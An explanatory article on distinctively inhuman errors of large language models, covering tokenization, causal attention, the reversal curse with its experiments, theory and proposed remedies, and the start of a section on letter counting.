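# Distinctively inhuman failures of large language models

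## How a language model reads text, and what counts as an inhuman error

Large language models are computer programs that write text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Companies have built chatbots such as ChatGPT on them, and programmers and mathematicians use them for work that would take an expert days. They also have inhuman failures, which are patterns of error that a careful person reading the same text would not make, such as miscounting the letters of a common word or changing an answer because someone reordered the options.

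In April 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could at last count the r's in "strawberry". The question had been a running joke since 2024, when most models got letter counts wrong about half the time, according to Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*. A journalist then tried it on GPT-5.5, OpenAI's latest model at the time, and got the right answer, three. When the journalist asked how many r's are in "cranberry", the model answered two. The correct answer is again three, and when questioned, the model blamed a "counting error". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) reports that another user got the answer one.

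Errors like this are informative because they can show how an answer was produced, which right answers often don't. Suppose two pupils both know that 12 × 12 is 144, but one has memorised the multiplication table and the other adds up twelves. Their methods can't be distinguished from that answer. If they are then asked for 13 × 14, the first pupil has no entry to look up. The second may say 169, which is exactly 13 less than the correct 182, as one would expect from someone who was adding thirteens and missed one. A person and a language model can likewise reach the same right answers by different methods, and their mistakes may show the difference, though how much a mistake can prove is disputed. Following a sentence through a model helps to show where its method differs from a human reader's.

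### From text to numbers

A language model does not receive text as letters. A fixed procedure, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. Willison (2023), in *Understanding GPT tokenizers*, ran the sentence "The dog eats the apples" through the tokenizer of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019:

| Piece of text | Token number |
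|---|---|
| "The" | 464 |
| " dog" | 3290 |
| " eats" | 25365 |
| " the" | 262 |
| " apples" | 22514 |

The model works from those five numbers. A word's token includes any space before the word and depends on capitalization, so "The" at the start of the sentence is 464 while " the" in the middle is 262. A reader sees the same word, but nothing in the numbers links the two, so the model has to learn the connection from how the tokens occur in text. OpenAI's help page *What are tokens and how to count them* shows the same thing with "red", which gets different numbers in different places.

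Developers usually build the vocabulary of tokens with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. It starts from the smallest units of text, finds the two neighbours that occur together most often in a large sample, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is as large as the developers want. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers, gives a typical size of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Frequent strings end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. In the Spanish version of Willison's sentence, "manzanas" (apples) is split into " man", "zan" and "as", and the first piece has the same number, 582, as the English word "man".

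A tokenizer could instead give every character its own number. *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) starts with a toy version whose vocabulary is the 65 characters that occur in a file of Shakespeare. The model then receives individual letters, but the input is much longer. "The dog eats the apples" has 23 characters and only 5 tokens. Because a model compares positions with one another, the work grows with the square of the length, from 25 pairs for the tokens to 529 for the characters. Developers have mostly chosen the shorter input. The same guide traces much of the odd behaviour of language models to tokenization. That is true of several inhuman failures, but others would occur even with a perfect tokenizer.

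Tokenizers also differ between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a new one, and Willison (2026) found that it split a long text into 7,335 tokens, compared with 5,039 for the previous model. OpenAI seems to have kept its tokenizer unchanged. In an experiment Willison cites, the same set of test texts came to 44,794 tokens on each of seven models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6. An error that depends on where the text is split could therefore appear or disappear with a new tokenizer, even if the rest of the model were no better or worse.

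### From numbers to a prediction

Each token number picks out a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that training has adjusted to reflect how the token is used. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, from 12 in a small model to 126 in the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Each layer has two parts. An attention step brings information from other positions in the text into the vector at each position, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass. The software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A model that generates each token from the ones before it is called autoregressive.

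The attention step has a restriction that matters for several of the failures. For each position *i* the layer computes a query vector *q*ᵢ, a key vector *k*ᵢ and a value vector *v*ᵢ. The share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j* depends on how well the query at *i* matches the key at *j*:

*a*(*i*, *j*) = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum runs over positions *m* from the first up to *i*. The output at *i* is the sum of the value vectors, each weighted by its share. The share is zero for any *j* later than *i*, so a position cannot draw on later ones. This is called causal attention. In the example sentence, the vector for " dog" takes nothing from " apples".

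A person who reaches a question at the bottom of a page can reread the page with the question in mind. In a model with causal attention, the question doesn't affect the vectors of the passage above it, although positions after the question can draw on both. In the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) list this restriction among the causes of models' sensitivity to order and say it operates regardless of what the training data contain.

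### What training leaves behind

A language model turns vectors into predictions using numbers called weights, and a large model has many billions of them. Developers set the weights by training the model on trillions of tokens of existing text. At each position, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Barolo gives the example of a model that has read the words "The study found that" and assigns a probability of 8% to "participants" and 3% to "students". The penalty is −ln 0.08, or about 2.5, if the next word is "participants", and about 3.5 if it is "students". The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual continuation more probable.

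The penalties over a whole text add up to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that text. This probability is called the text's output probability, and any string has one, whether it is a proverb or the answer to a sum. The penalty depends only on what somebody happened to write next, not on whether it is true. Predicting text well requires a great deal of knowledge, so a model picks up facts and skills, but in the form that helps it predict.

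A language model has knowledge in the weights, which it learned in training, and knowledge in the context, which comes from the text it is processing, including whatever it has written so far. Knowledge in the weights stops at a cutoff date, which for GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, was the end of September 2024. GPT-5 can handle up to 400,000 tokens of context. Attention can draw directly on a fact in the context at the positions where it appears, but a fact in the weights has no position, and the model has to reproduce it from whatever cue the question provides. The reversal curse, for example, affects facts in the weights but largely does not affect facts in the context.

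A model can also work out only so much at once. It has a fixed number of layers, so if it answers immediately, it has the same number of steps for each token of its answer, however hard the question. It can get around this limit with a chain of thought, which is intermediate text written before the final answer. Each token it writes becomes part of the context for later forward passes. For "cranberry", it can write out c, r, a, n, b, e, r, r, y as separate items and then count from that list.

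Reasoning training strengthens this habit. Developers give the model problems with checkable answers, let it make many attempts, and use reinforcement learning to make the chains of thought that ended in correct answers more likely. Many recent models have had this training, so a model may make an error when it has to answer at once but not when it can write first.

### Three conditions

Plenty of the mistakes that language models make have nothing inhuman about them. An error counts as an inhuman failure if it meets three conditions:

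1. The task is easy for a literate adult who has the text to hand.
2. The model does harder things of the same kind.
3. The errors follow a variable that should not matter.

Requiring an easy task excludes failures at research mathematics, where most people would fail too. That people find the task easy is an assumption, and somebody ought to test it. Requiring success at harder tasks excludes models that are merely weak. If a small model cannot add at all, we learn little from its getting 17 + 25 wrong. The variable makes an odd error possible to study, because an experimenter can keep the meaning of a question fixed, change something that a reader would ignore, and measure whether accuracy changes.

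An error must meet a stricter test than strangeness to count as inhuman. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) argues that weirdness distinguishes AI errors more than their number or severity does. Human mistakes cluster at the edge of what a person knows, and the person often admits to not knowing. Language models, on this account, make mistakes at seemingly random times and with undiminished confidence. But errors that look random across a mixed set of questions can turn out to be quite regular once someone sorts the questions by the right variable.

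The "cranberry" answer easily meets the first two conditions, since a model that miscounts the letters in that word can write a program to count the letters in a whole book. One conversation can't establish the remaining condition, which requires showing that the errors depend on how the tokenizer splits a word and not just on the word's length, since people might also miscount long words.

Another of TechRadar's questions, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, is harder to classify. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 both recommended walking, which leaves the car at home, while Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok avoided this mistake. The question is easy for anyone who considers the purpose of the trip, but hurried people also fall for trick questions. A single question cannot show which variable, if any, the error varies with.

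Errors caused by ordinary ignorance don't count as inhuman. If a model's training text ends in September 2024, its weights contain no information about who won an election that November, and a person who had seen no news since September would lack the same information. Adding the result to the model's context should correct the error.

The category also excludes false statements that a person might make, such as a popular misconception that a model repeats because many people wrote it down. Song and colleagues similarly separate errors that people typically avoid, which arise because models lack some basic ability, from errors that reproduce human biases such as anchoring, in which an early piece of information sways later judgments. The distinction is not always clear. Song and colleagues class sensitivity to the order of information as human-like, and Schneier and Sanders point out that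 the wording of an opinion poll can drastically change people's answers. Whether a model's sensitivity to order or wording is inhuman therefore depends on how large the effect is in people and whether it takes the same form.

By late 2026, the best models made fewer errors on easy tasks than before, but they still made some. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google DeepMind, collects 544 prompts that are simple to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to fail. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and close variants of a question. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score on that measure, 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

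These figures probably overstate how often models fail easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had answered incorrectly at least once in four tries. Failures to perceive something in an image made up 73% of the wrong answers. Errors in reading text were the smaller part of the rest, and extra reasoning helped more with them.

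The filters in that test come close to the first two conditions, but they do not require a variable. The best-studied failures with text do have one:

- The reversal curse depends on the direction in which the training text stated a fact.
- Errors in counting and spelling letters depend on how the tokenizer cuts the word.
- Errors in comparing and adding numbers depend on how it cuts the digits.
- Erratic handling of glitch tokens depends on how rarely the token occurred in training; a related error arises when someone asks for an emoji that does not exist.
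- Errors in decoding a message depend on how probable the right answer is as a piece of text.
- Steering by gibberish or irrelevant prompts depends on strings that mean nothing to a reader or have no bearing on the question.
- Format sensitivity depends on layout, labels and punctuation.
- Order sensitivity depends on the arrangement of the answer options or of the parts of the prompt.

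## The reversal curse: facts that can be recalled in only one direction

In 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, could name the actor Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, it failed to name Tom Cruise. Anyone who can see the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" can answer both questions. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) reported this example and named the failure. A model with the reversal curse learns in training that A is B and can produce B when given A, but cannot produce A when given B.

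The reversal curse is a failure of prediction, and it may also be a failure of logic. Writers vary the order of their sentences, so a text that contains "A is B" makes it more likely that "B is A" appears somewhere else. A model that had learned this pattern would raise the probability of "B is A" after learning "A is B", but these models don't. "A is B" also implies "B is A", but Berglund and colleagues are careful not to conclude that the models fail to make this inference. Language models learn to predict what people write, so a model might have made the inference without its answers showing it.

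### Invented facts

To control what a model had read, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 make up celebrities and sorted them into three groups of 30. In the first group, every training sentence put the name before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In the second, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give a model the chance to learn that facts of this kind can be stated either way. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each order its group used, which made 3,600 short documents in total.

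The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, which means that they continued its training on the new documents. They asked about the one-way facts in wordings that the model had not seen. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, got these scores:

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
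| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is partly a result of the scoring, which required an exact match, because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name. In the reverse direction, the model did no better than picking names at random.

A model could score zero and still have learned something, because the right name might have become more probable without becoming the most probable. Berglund and colleagues tested this by comparing the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training data. They trained four sizes of GPT-3 three times each and found no statistically significant difference in any of the 12 runs. In 11 of them, the random name was on average slightly more likely than the right one. People also recall sequences less well backwards than forwards, but the researchers knew of no human effect as stark as this.

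Lukas Berglund and his colleagues could not remove the reversal curse by varying the training settings, repeating the experiment on Meta's Llama model, enlarging the dataset to 40,000 documents or using another method of fine-tuning. Training on 30 facts in both orders did not help the model reverse the others either. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li independently found the same failure in models they trained from scratch, so it does not come from fine-tuning alone.

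### Celebrities, instructions and influence

The best-known numbers come from real people. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded for 33% of the pairs, even though they asked ten times and counted one correct answer as a success. (A figure caption in the same paper has 28%.)

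This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented celebrities, because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. Presumably many more pages mention Tom Cruise first and then his mother than the reverse, but nobody counted them. The two percentages also have different bases. The pairs include only those for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so its score for naming the parent on these pairs is 100% by construction. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid giving out information about individuals, so it could have declined some questions it was able to answer. Berglund and colleagues checked for this by testing Llama models that had no such training, and these were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

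Another experiment used instructions instead of facts. The training documents told a model either "Answer [question] with [answer]" or "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". For 1,000 of the 1,100 question-answer pairs, the training data also included an example of the question being asked and answered. The experiment tested whether the model would follow the instructions for the other 100. Llama models of three sizes scored above 80% when the instruction put the question first and below 7% when it put the answer first. Even those correct answers in the second case were probably luck, since a model can sometimes be right by repeating a related answer from its training.

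All of these models learned their new facts from small artificial datasets. Roger Grosse and colleagues (2023) studied ordinary pretraining, the long first stage in which a model reads general text. They used influence functions, a method that estimates how much one training example changes a given output. For a prompt containing A and a continuation B, training examples in which A came before B had far more influence than those in which B came first. Examples with B first seemed to help only by making B more probable in general. The same held for translation from English into Mandarin. The method relies on approximations, and the models were private. But the models had up to 52 billion weights, and the finding fits the results of the experiments with invented celebrities.

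### The same fact in the context

Berglund and colleagues also ran a control that rules out the simplest explanation, that the models do not understand what "is" means. They put the statement about the invented celebrity into the prompt, after three worked examples, and asked for it in reverse. Every size of GPT-3 scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.7% in one.

When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use attention to match the description in the question to the same description in the sentence and retrieve the name beside it. Whether the name or the description comes first in the sentence makes little difference.

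Very weak models fail even when the fact is in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) gave models the text "The son of Michael is John. The father of John is" and compared the probabilities of the two names. GPT-2 gave "John" a much higher probability, apparently because that name ended the previous sentence. Mistral 7B, a larger model from 2023, did not make this mistake. The paper also introduced a model that compresses each sentence into a single vector, which was meant to capture the relation rather than the word order. This model rated the wrong name roughly 12 times as likely as the right one after training on 12 million tokens, and roughly 3 times as likely with 50 million. That was an improvement over a GPT-2 trained on the same text, but the model still favored the wrong name. The test also does not measure recall of facts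 stored in the weights.

### Why learning "A then B" leaves "B then A" alone

The reversal curse arises because training teaches the model to predict each token only from the tokens before it. When the text is "Alice's husband is Bob", the training step at "is" makes "Bob" more probable as the continuation of "Alice" and "husband". One token later, "Bob" is also an input, but the model has to predict what follows it, perhaps a full stop, so it never has to produce "Alice" from "Bob".

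A toy model makes this concrete. Let there be two couples, Alice and Bob, and Carol and Dave. The model is just a table with a column for each name it might read and a row for each name it might produce. To turn a column of scores into probabilities, it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. All scores start at 0, so every name has a probability of 25%. With a learning rate of 1, one training step on "Alice, Bob" raises the right answer's score by 1 minus its probability, which is 0.75, and lowers each wrong answer's score by its own probability, 0.25. After one step on each couple, the table looks like this:

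| Score for producing | after reading Alice | after reading Carol | after reading Bob | after reading Dave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Dave | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The probability that the model produces Bob when given Alice has now risen from 25% to 48%. When given Bob, the model still assigns all four names the same probability, because the training never used the column for Bob. More training on the same couples does not help. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a one-layer model, building on a 2024 analysis by Hanlin Zhu and colleagues. As training continues, the probability of Bob given Alice approaches 1, while the probability of Alice given Bob stays at exactly 1 divided by the size of the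 vocabulary.

The table is too simple in one respect. Its entries are independent, whereas a real model computes its scores by multiplying matrices, so a change made for one fact can spill over into others. One might hope that some of this spillover would supply the reverse facts. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, show that in a one-layer model it does not. Their model reads a name *s* and a relation *r*, such as "husband", and computes

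scores = ½ *W* *z*ₛ + ½ *W* *z*ᵣ

where *z*ₛ and *z*ᵣ are the vectors for the name and the relation, and *W* is the product of two matrices that the training adjusts. The vector for "wife" is the negative of the vector for "husband", an idealized version of the way real models often place opposite relations in opposite directions.

Many different matrices *W* would fit the training facts. An earlier theorem identifies the kind of solution that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends towards. Among all the matrices that put each right answer ahead of every wrong one by at least 1, it is the one with the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and a small one roughly means that a few simple patterns account for the whole matrix. Ma and colleagues then prove that if there are at least two couples and the training data contain only the "husband"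 facts, this solution satisfies

score(Alice | Bob, wife) − score(Carol | Bob, wife) = 0

and the same goes for every other husband and every other wife. Their matrix has the same layout as the table above. The bottom left quarter holds the facts in the direction of training. The answers to the reverse questions would have to be in the top right quarter, and there the entry for the right wife is no larger than the entries for the others. When the researchers trained such a model on ten pairs, they got the predicted matrix.

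Attention in this model always gives equal weight to the name and the relation, so the model's failure does not come from difficulty in handling positions. The failure depends only on which names were inputs in training and which were answers. Berglund and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2023. A training step on "A is B" only improves the current prediction, which does not require storing anything about A with B, even though storing it would be useful.

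There is evidence that large models also store facts separately for each direction, which proofs about a single layer cannot establish. Kevin Meng and colleagues developed a way to edit individual facts in a trained model's weights, and found that an edit made in one direction did not carry over to the other.

### Word order or the meaning of "father"

The failures on the celebrity questions could have another explanation. To get from "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" to "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise", a model has to reverse the order of the names and also know that "son" is the inverse of "mother". Perhaps it fails at the second step.

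Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, designed questions that separate the two steps. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented families. Some families appeared with every relation stated in both directions, so that the models could learn how "father" and "son" go together. For the test families, the text contained only one direction, such as "A is the father of B". The researchers then asked two kinds of question:

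- "Who is the son of A?" requires the model to know that "son" is the inverse of "father", but the answer, B, still comes after A.
- "Who is the father of B?" uses the same relation word as the training sentence, but the model has to go from B back to A.

The models answered the question about the son correctly more than 95% of the time in the best conditions, but did far worse on the question about the father. If they had not learned what the relation means, the question about the son would have been the harder one. Symmetric relations such as "friend" showed the same pattern to about the same degree, even though they have no separate inverse to learn. The models also learned each person's job from sentences in both orders ("A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A"), and for jobs the gap between the two directions almost vanished.

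This is good evidence that word order causes the failure, at least in models of this kind. But the text came from a few sentence templates, most results rest on a single training run, and the researchers did not test reversal in models trained on ordinary text. They did find that models need some training to learn what relation words mean. Given "A is the father of B. B is the son of", with names it had never seen, a GPT-2 trained on ordinary text produced the right name 6% of the time. After further training on 50,000 invented families, it did so 99% of the time. GPT-2 therefore seems to have had trouble with Michael and John because its training included too few examples of such relations.

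### When the answer is among the options

A multiple-choice question puts both A and B into the context, even if the fact that links them is only in the weights. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned several models on the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues and tested them with open questions and with four options. The results for Meta's Llama 3 8B are typical. For open questions the score is the share of the right answer's words that the response contained, and for multiple choice it is the percentage correct, where guessing would give 25%:

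| Order in training | Open: name given | Open: description given | Options: name given | Options: description given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 94.4 | 2.7 | 71.8 | 78.3 |
| Description, then name | 4.9 | 86.1 | 28.1 | 31.4 |

The model shows the usual reversal curse on open questions, but when given answer options, it could handle both directions for facts it had learned name first. Lin and colleagues conclude that models can grasp that A and B are equivalent but have trouble recalling facts backwards. However, the multiple-choice result may not show that models grasp this equivalence. When a question lists four names, a model can go from each name to its description, the direction it learned, and choose the name that fits without recalling anything in reverse.

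The bottom row is stranger, because the model could usually give the name when asked directly but did little better than guessing when the right name was one of four options. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to start from names. When they told models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, 70% to 100% of those facts had a name as the subject, depending on the model and the type of question. If a model learned about a celebrity description first, starting from the name doesn't help it recall the description. One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies", but it wrote that the composer was Xavier Pendleton, one of the wrong options, and chose him.

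This bias was hard to remove. Lin and colleagues extended the training from 3 passes through the data to 20, and accuracy stayed near chance. When they added practice questions about other celebrities, the models improved only on those celebrities. The same bias toward names appeared when they asked models without special training about real people. They did not establish its cause or test the leading commercial models. But the results suggest writing sentences with the name first when fine-tuning a model on facts about people.

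### Training on reversed text

If a model cannot recall A from B because it was trained only to predict B from A, the obvious remedy is to train it in both directions. This worked for the job sentences in the study by Zhu and colleagues when each fact appeared in both orders. It is harder to do for all the facts on the internet. A few facts appear millions of times in many phrasings, but most appear rarely, and a fact that appears once appears in only one order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that more ordinary text will not solve the problem.

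One proposed solution is to train the model on every text twice, once as written and once backwards, so a sentence that names Cruise before Mary Lee Pfeiffer also appears with her name first. The model learns the backwards text as if it were a second language, and it still writes normally when the prompt is normal.

The result depends heavily on what is reversed. If the software reverses the order of the words, the model learns to produce "Pfeiffer Lee Mary" when the answer should be "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". In a test with made-up code names, reversing word by word gave 95.8% accuracy on reverse questions when the names had two words, 16.9% when they had three and 2.0% when they had five. Keeping each name whole gave 100% in every case. So did cutting the text into random chunks and reversing their order, provided the chunks could be as long as the names.

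For a model with 7 billion weights, reverse training with random chunks raised the score on the invented celebrities from 0% to 99% for producing names from descriptions, and from 4% to 70% for producing descriptions from names. The method worked less well on 100,000 invented biographies, each of which gave a person's name followed by six details, such as the birth date. After reverse training, the models could produce the name from all six details about 99% of the time, but almost never from the birth date alone. In the reversed biographies the name came after all the details, so the models learned only one new direction of recall, from the details together to the name.

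The gains were also much smaller when Golovneva and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion weights from the start on both ordinary text and reversed text. Given a celebrity's parent, the best version named the celebrity on the first try 3.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% for a model trained with the same amount of computing on ordinary text only. With ten tries, the figures were 10.4% and 3.9%. The reverse-trained model had to spend half of its training on reversed text, and it scored slightly lower on standard tests, averaging 47.6% against 49.4%.

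### Filling in blanks

Changing the task can also make a model predict A from B. The model can fill in blanks using the text on both sides, instead of predicting the next token. In "___ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", it then has to predict the name from the description, even though the name comes first in the sentence.

In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) provide the cleanest comparison. They fine-tuned GLM, a language model that can learn by either next-token prediction or blank-filling, on the invented celebrities. With next-token prediction, it scored 0% on reverse questions at both sizes tested, but with blank-filling it scored 88% at the smaller size and 74% at the larger. The facts and the starting model were the same, so the difference comes from the training method. The team also adapted blank-filling for Llama, which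 normally uses only earlier text, and gained about 70 percentage points.

Masked diffusion models, a newer kind of language model, start from a text made up entirely of blanks and fill them in over several rounds, in any order. Jeon and colleagues taught two such models, LLaDA and Dream, facts in one direction and tested them in the other. They did the same with three models that write from left to right, including Qwen-3.5, a recent model with reasoning training. On facts about parents and children, the diffusion models answered 44% to 54% of the reverse questions correctly, and the left-to-right models 0.5% to 16%. On a set of varied facts, the diffusion models scored 35% and 82%, and the left-to-right models all scored below 3%.

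The success of blank-filling is less obvious than it looks. In training, the blank comes before B: "___ is B". In a reverse question the answer comes after B: "B is ___". The model has to produce A from B in both cases, but B is now on the other side, and practice with one arrangement need not help with the other. Jeon and colleagues explain why it does. In a one-layer model, the contribution that a token B at position *j* makes to the score of A at position *i* is a product,

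*α*(*i*, *j*) · *Y*(A, B)

where *α*(*i*, *j*) is the share of attention that the blank gives to B, and *Y*(A, B) is an entry in a table like the one for Alice and Bob. In most current models position affects only the attention. The entry *Y*(A, B) is the same wherever B stands, so if "___ is B" has strengthened it, "B is ___" benefits as well, as long as the blank pays enough attention to B.

If this explanation is right, models should do worse on the reverse question when information about position is added to the vector of the token itself, as in some older methods, because B at one place in the text is then not quite the same input as B at another. The researchers tested this by training one-layer models on short strings in which one token always came before its partner. The models got 11.5% of the reverse questions right with the older method, 43.1% with RoPE, which most current models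 use, and 99.8% with ALiBi, under which the attention score for B changes only by a fixed amount when B moves. A one-layer model that read from left to right got none right.

### One fact or two

A person who learns that Alice is married to Bob seems to use one piece of knowledge to answer both who Alice's spouse is and who Bob's is. Blank-filling gets models to answer both questions too, but they may not store the fact the same way a person does. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines the models' internals to find out whether they do.

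The researchers first tested what training must contain for a model to recall facts in reverse. In one test, a small model learned facts about 1,000 invented entities. Its training included all but 200 of the 40,000 possible statements, counting both directions, so it had ample evidence that these relations can be reversed. When trained to predict the next token, it still scored close to 0% on the missing 200, but when trained to fill in blanks, it got all of them right. When the researchers kept the blank from ever falling on A, the score went back to 0%, and the same happened with two other sets of facts. Seeing thousands of other facts stated in both directions did not help unless the model also had to produce A as an answer during training.

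Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the model's internal vectors at the moment of answering. The vector for "A, therefore B" was no closer to the vector for "B, therefore A" than to the vectors for unrelated facts. If both directions drew on a single stored fact, it should have been closer. The researchers also looked for a standard step that leads from any fact to its reverse, by training a simple classifier to distinguish such steps from steps between different facts. In Google's Gemma 3, a left-to-right model that they had trained with a version of blank-filling, the classifier did no better than chance when the other fact was unrelated. In BERT, an older model trained by filling in blanks, it mostly confused reversals with steps to other facts about the same entity. The researchers conclude that the models had stored two separate entries for each fact, one for each direction. Their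 classifier could only detect linear patterns, so a more complicated link between the entries remains possible.

This result and Jeon and colleagues' explanation that blank-filling succeeds because of a shared entry can both be true, because the two studies mean different things by the reverse of a fact. For Jeon and colleagues, "___ is B" and "B is ___" share an entry because both require the model to produce A from B. Coda-Forno and colleagues compare producing A from B with producing B from A. These are different entries in the table of couples, one in the top right quarter and one in the bottom left, and blank-filling trains each through its own examples. A model trained by blank-filling therefore doesn't depend on the position of the words, but it still learns as two facts what a person would consider one.

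Ma and colleagues come closest to getting a model to recall the reverse direction without training on it. They add an "identity bridge" of sentences that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". A single couple shows why this might work. Suppose the rows and columns of a two-by-two matrix stand for Alice and Bob. With the bridge, training sets the entries from Alice to Alice, Alice to Bob, and Bob to Bob, which we can take to be 1. The entry from Bob to Alice, *x*, is untrained. The matrix's nuclear norm is √5, or about 2.24, if *x* is 0, and exactly 2 if *x* is 1. Gradient descent tends towards the smaller norm, so it moves *x* towards 1. Ma and colleagues prove that in their one-layer model, with two or more couples, the bridge makes the right wife score higher than anyone else.

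The plain version of this idea failed in a real language model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on 100 made-up couples, and adding "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help at all. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" worked better, because it makes the model produce Alice as somebody's wife, even though it never mentions Bob. With that sentence, and with each original fact repeated six times, the model answered about 50% of the reverse questions, compared with none before. Some of the remaining errors arose because the new sentences can also teach a model to repeat whichever name it has just read, so that it answers that the wife of Bob is Bob.

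The result also depended on how many tokens each name was split into. When the researchers replaced the names with single-token numbers, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. With three-token names, such as "Catalina", it dropped to 10%.

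## Counting and spelling letters hidden inside tokens

When someone asks GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, "How many R's are in strawberry?", the tokenizer turns the question into eight numbers: 5299, 1991, 460, 885, 553, 306, 101830 and 30. The seventh, 101830, stands for the whole word " strawberry", including the space before it. The number does not show that the word has ten letters or that three of them are r's, and it has no visible connection to 460, the number for " R". *LLMs can't see pixels or characters*, a post on the LessWrong forum that lists these numbers, concludes that the model can answer only if it has memorized facts about token 101830.

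Other forms of the word use different tokens. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" without a leading space into "str", "aw" and "berry" (token numbers 496, 675 and 15717), as legoktm (2024) shows in *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* The variants with capitals or leading punctuation listed in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) use 22 different tokens in total. A model has to learn which letters each token contains.

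### Invisible letters

Language models can spell words even though they do not receive them as sequences of letters. Barolo attributes the strawberry error to this missing input, which is the usual explanation for wrong letter counts, but that explanation would also suggest that models cannot spell. When a commenter on the LessWrong post told GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write the letters of "strawberry" one per line with a running count of the r's, it reached three. The commenter compared the model to a person who hears the word spoken. That person cannot see the letters either, but knows the spelling and can count from it.

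A model therefore stores the spelling in its weights and can retrieve it by writing out the letters. This does not explain why it so often gives the wrong number when it answers immediately.

A model would not need to spell the word to count its letters. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, points out that the number of r's in a text is the sum of the numbers of r's in its tokens:

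r's in "strawberry" = r's in "str" + r's in "aw" + r's in "berry" = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3

A table of how many times each letter appears in each token would therefore be enough, provided the model could add up the entries. With 200,000 tokens and 26 letters, the table has 5.2 million entries, which is small for a model with billions of weights. Boman concludes that hiding letters inside tokens does not make exact counting impossible, but does not test the argument with experiments or establish whether training ever leads a model to build or use such a table.

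Researchers can test the simple explanation by feeding a word to the model one letter at a time, since a tokenizer's vocabulary includes single letters. Zheng, Liu and colleagues did this in *Broken Tokens?* (2025) with Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. They chose 1,001 strings that are normally single tokens of 5 to 10 characters and asked the model how many times the most common letter occurred in each. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5%, so separating the letters removed only about a fifth of the errors.

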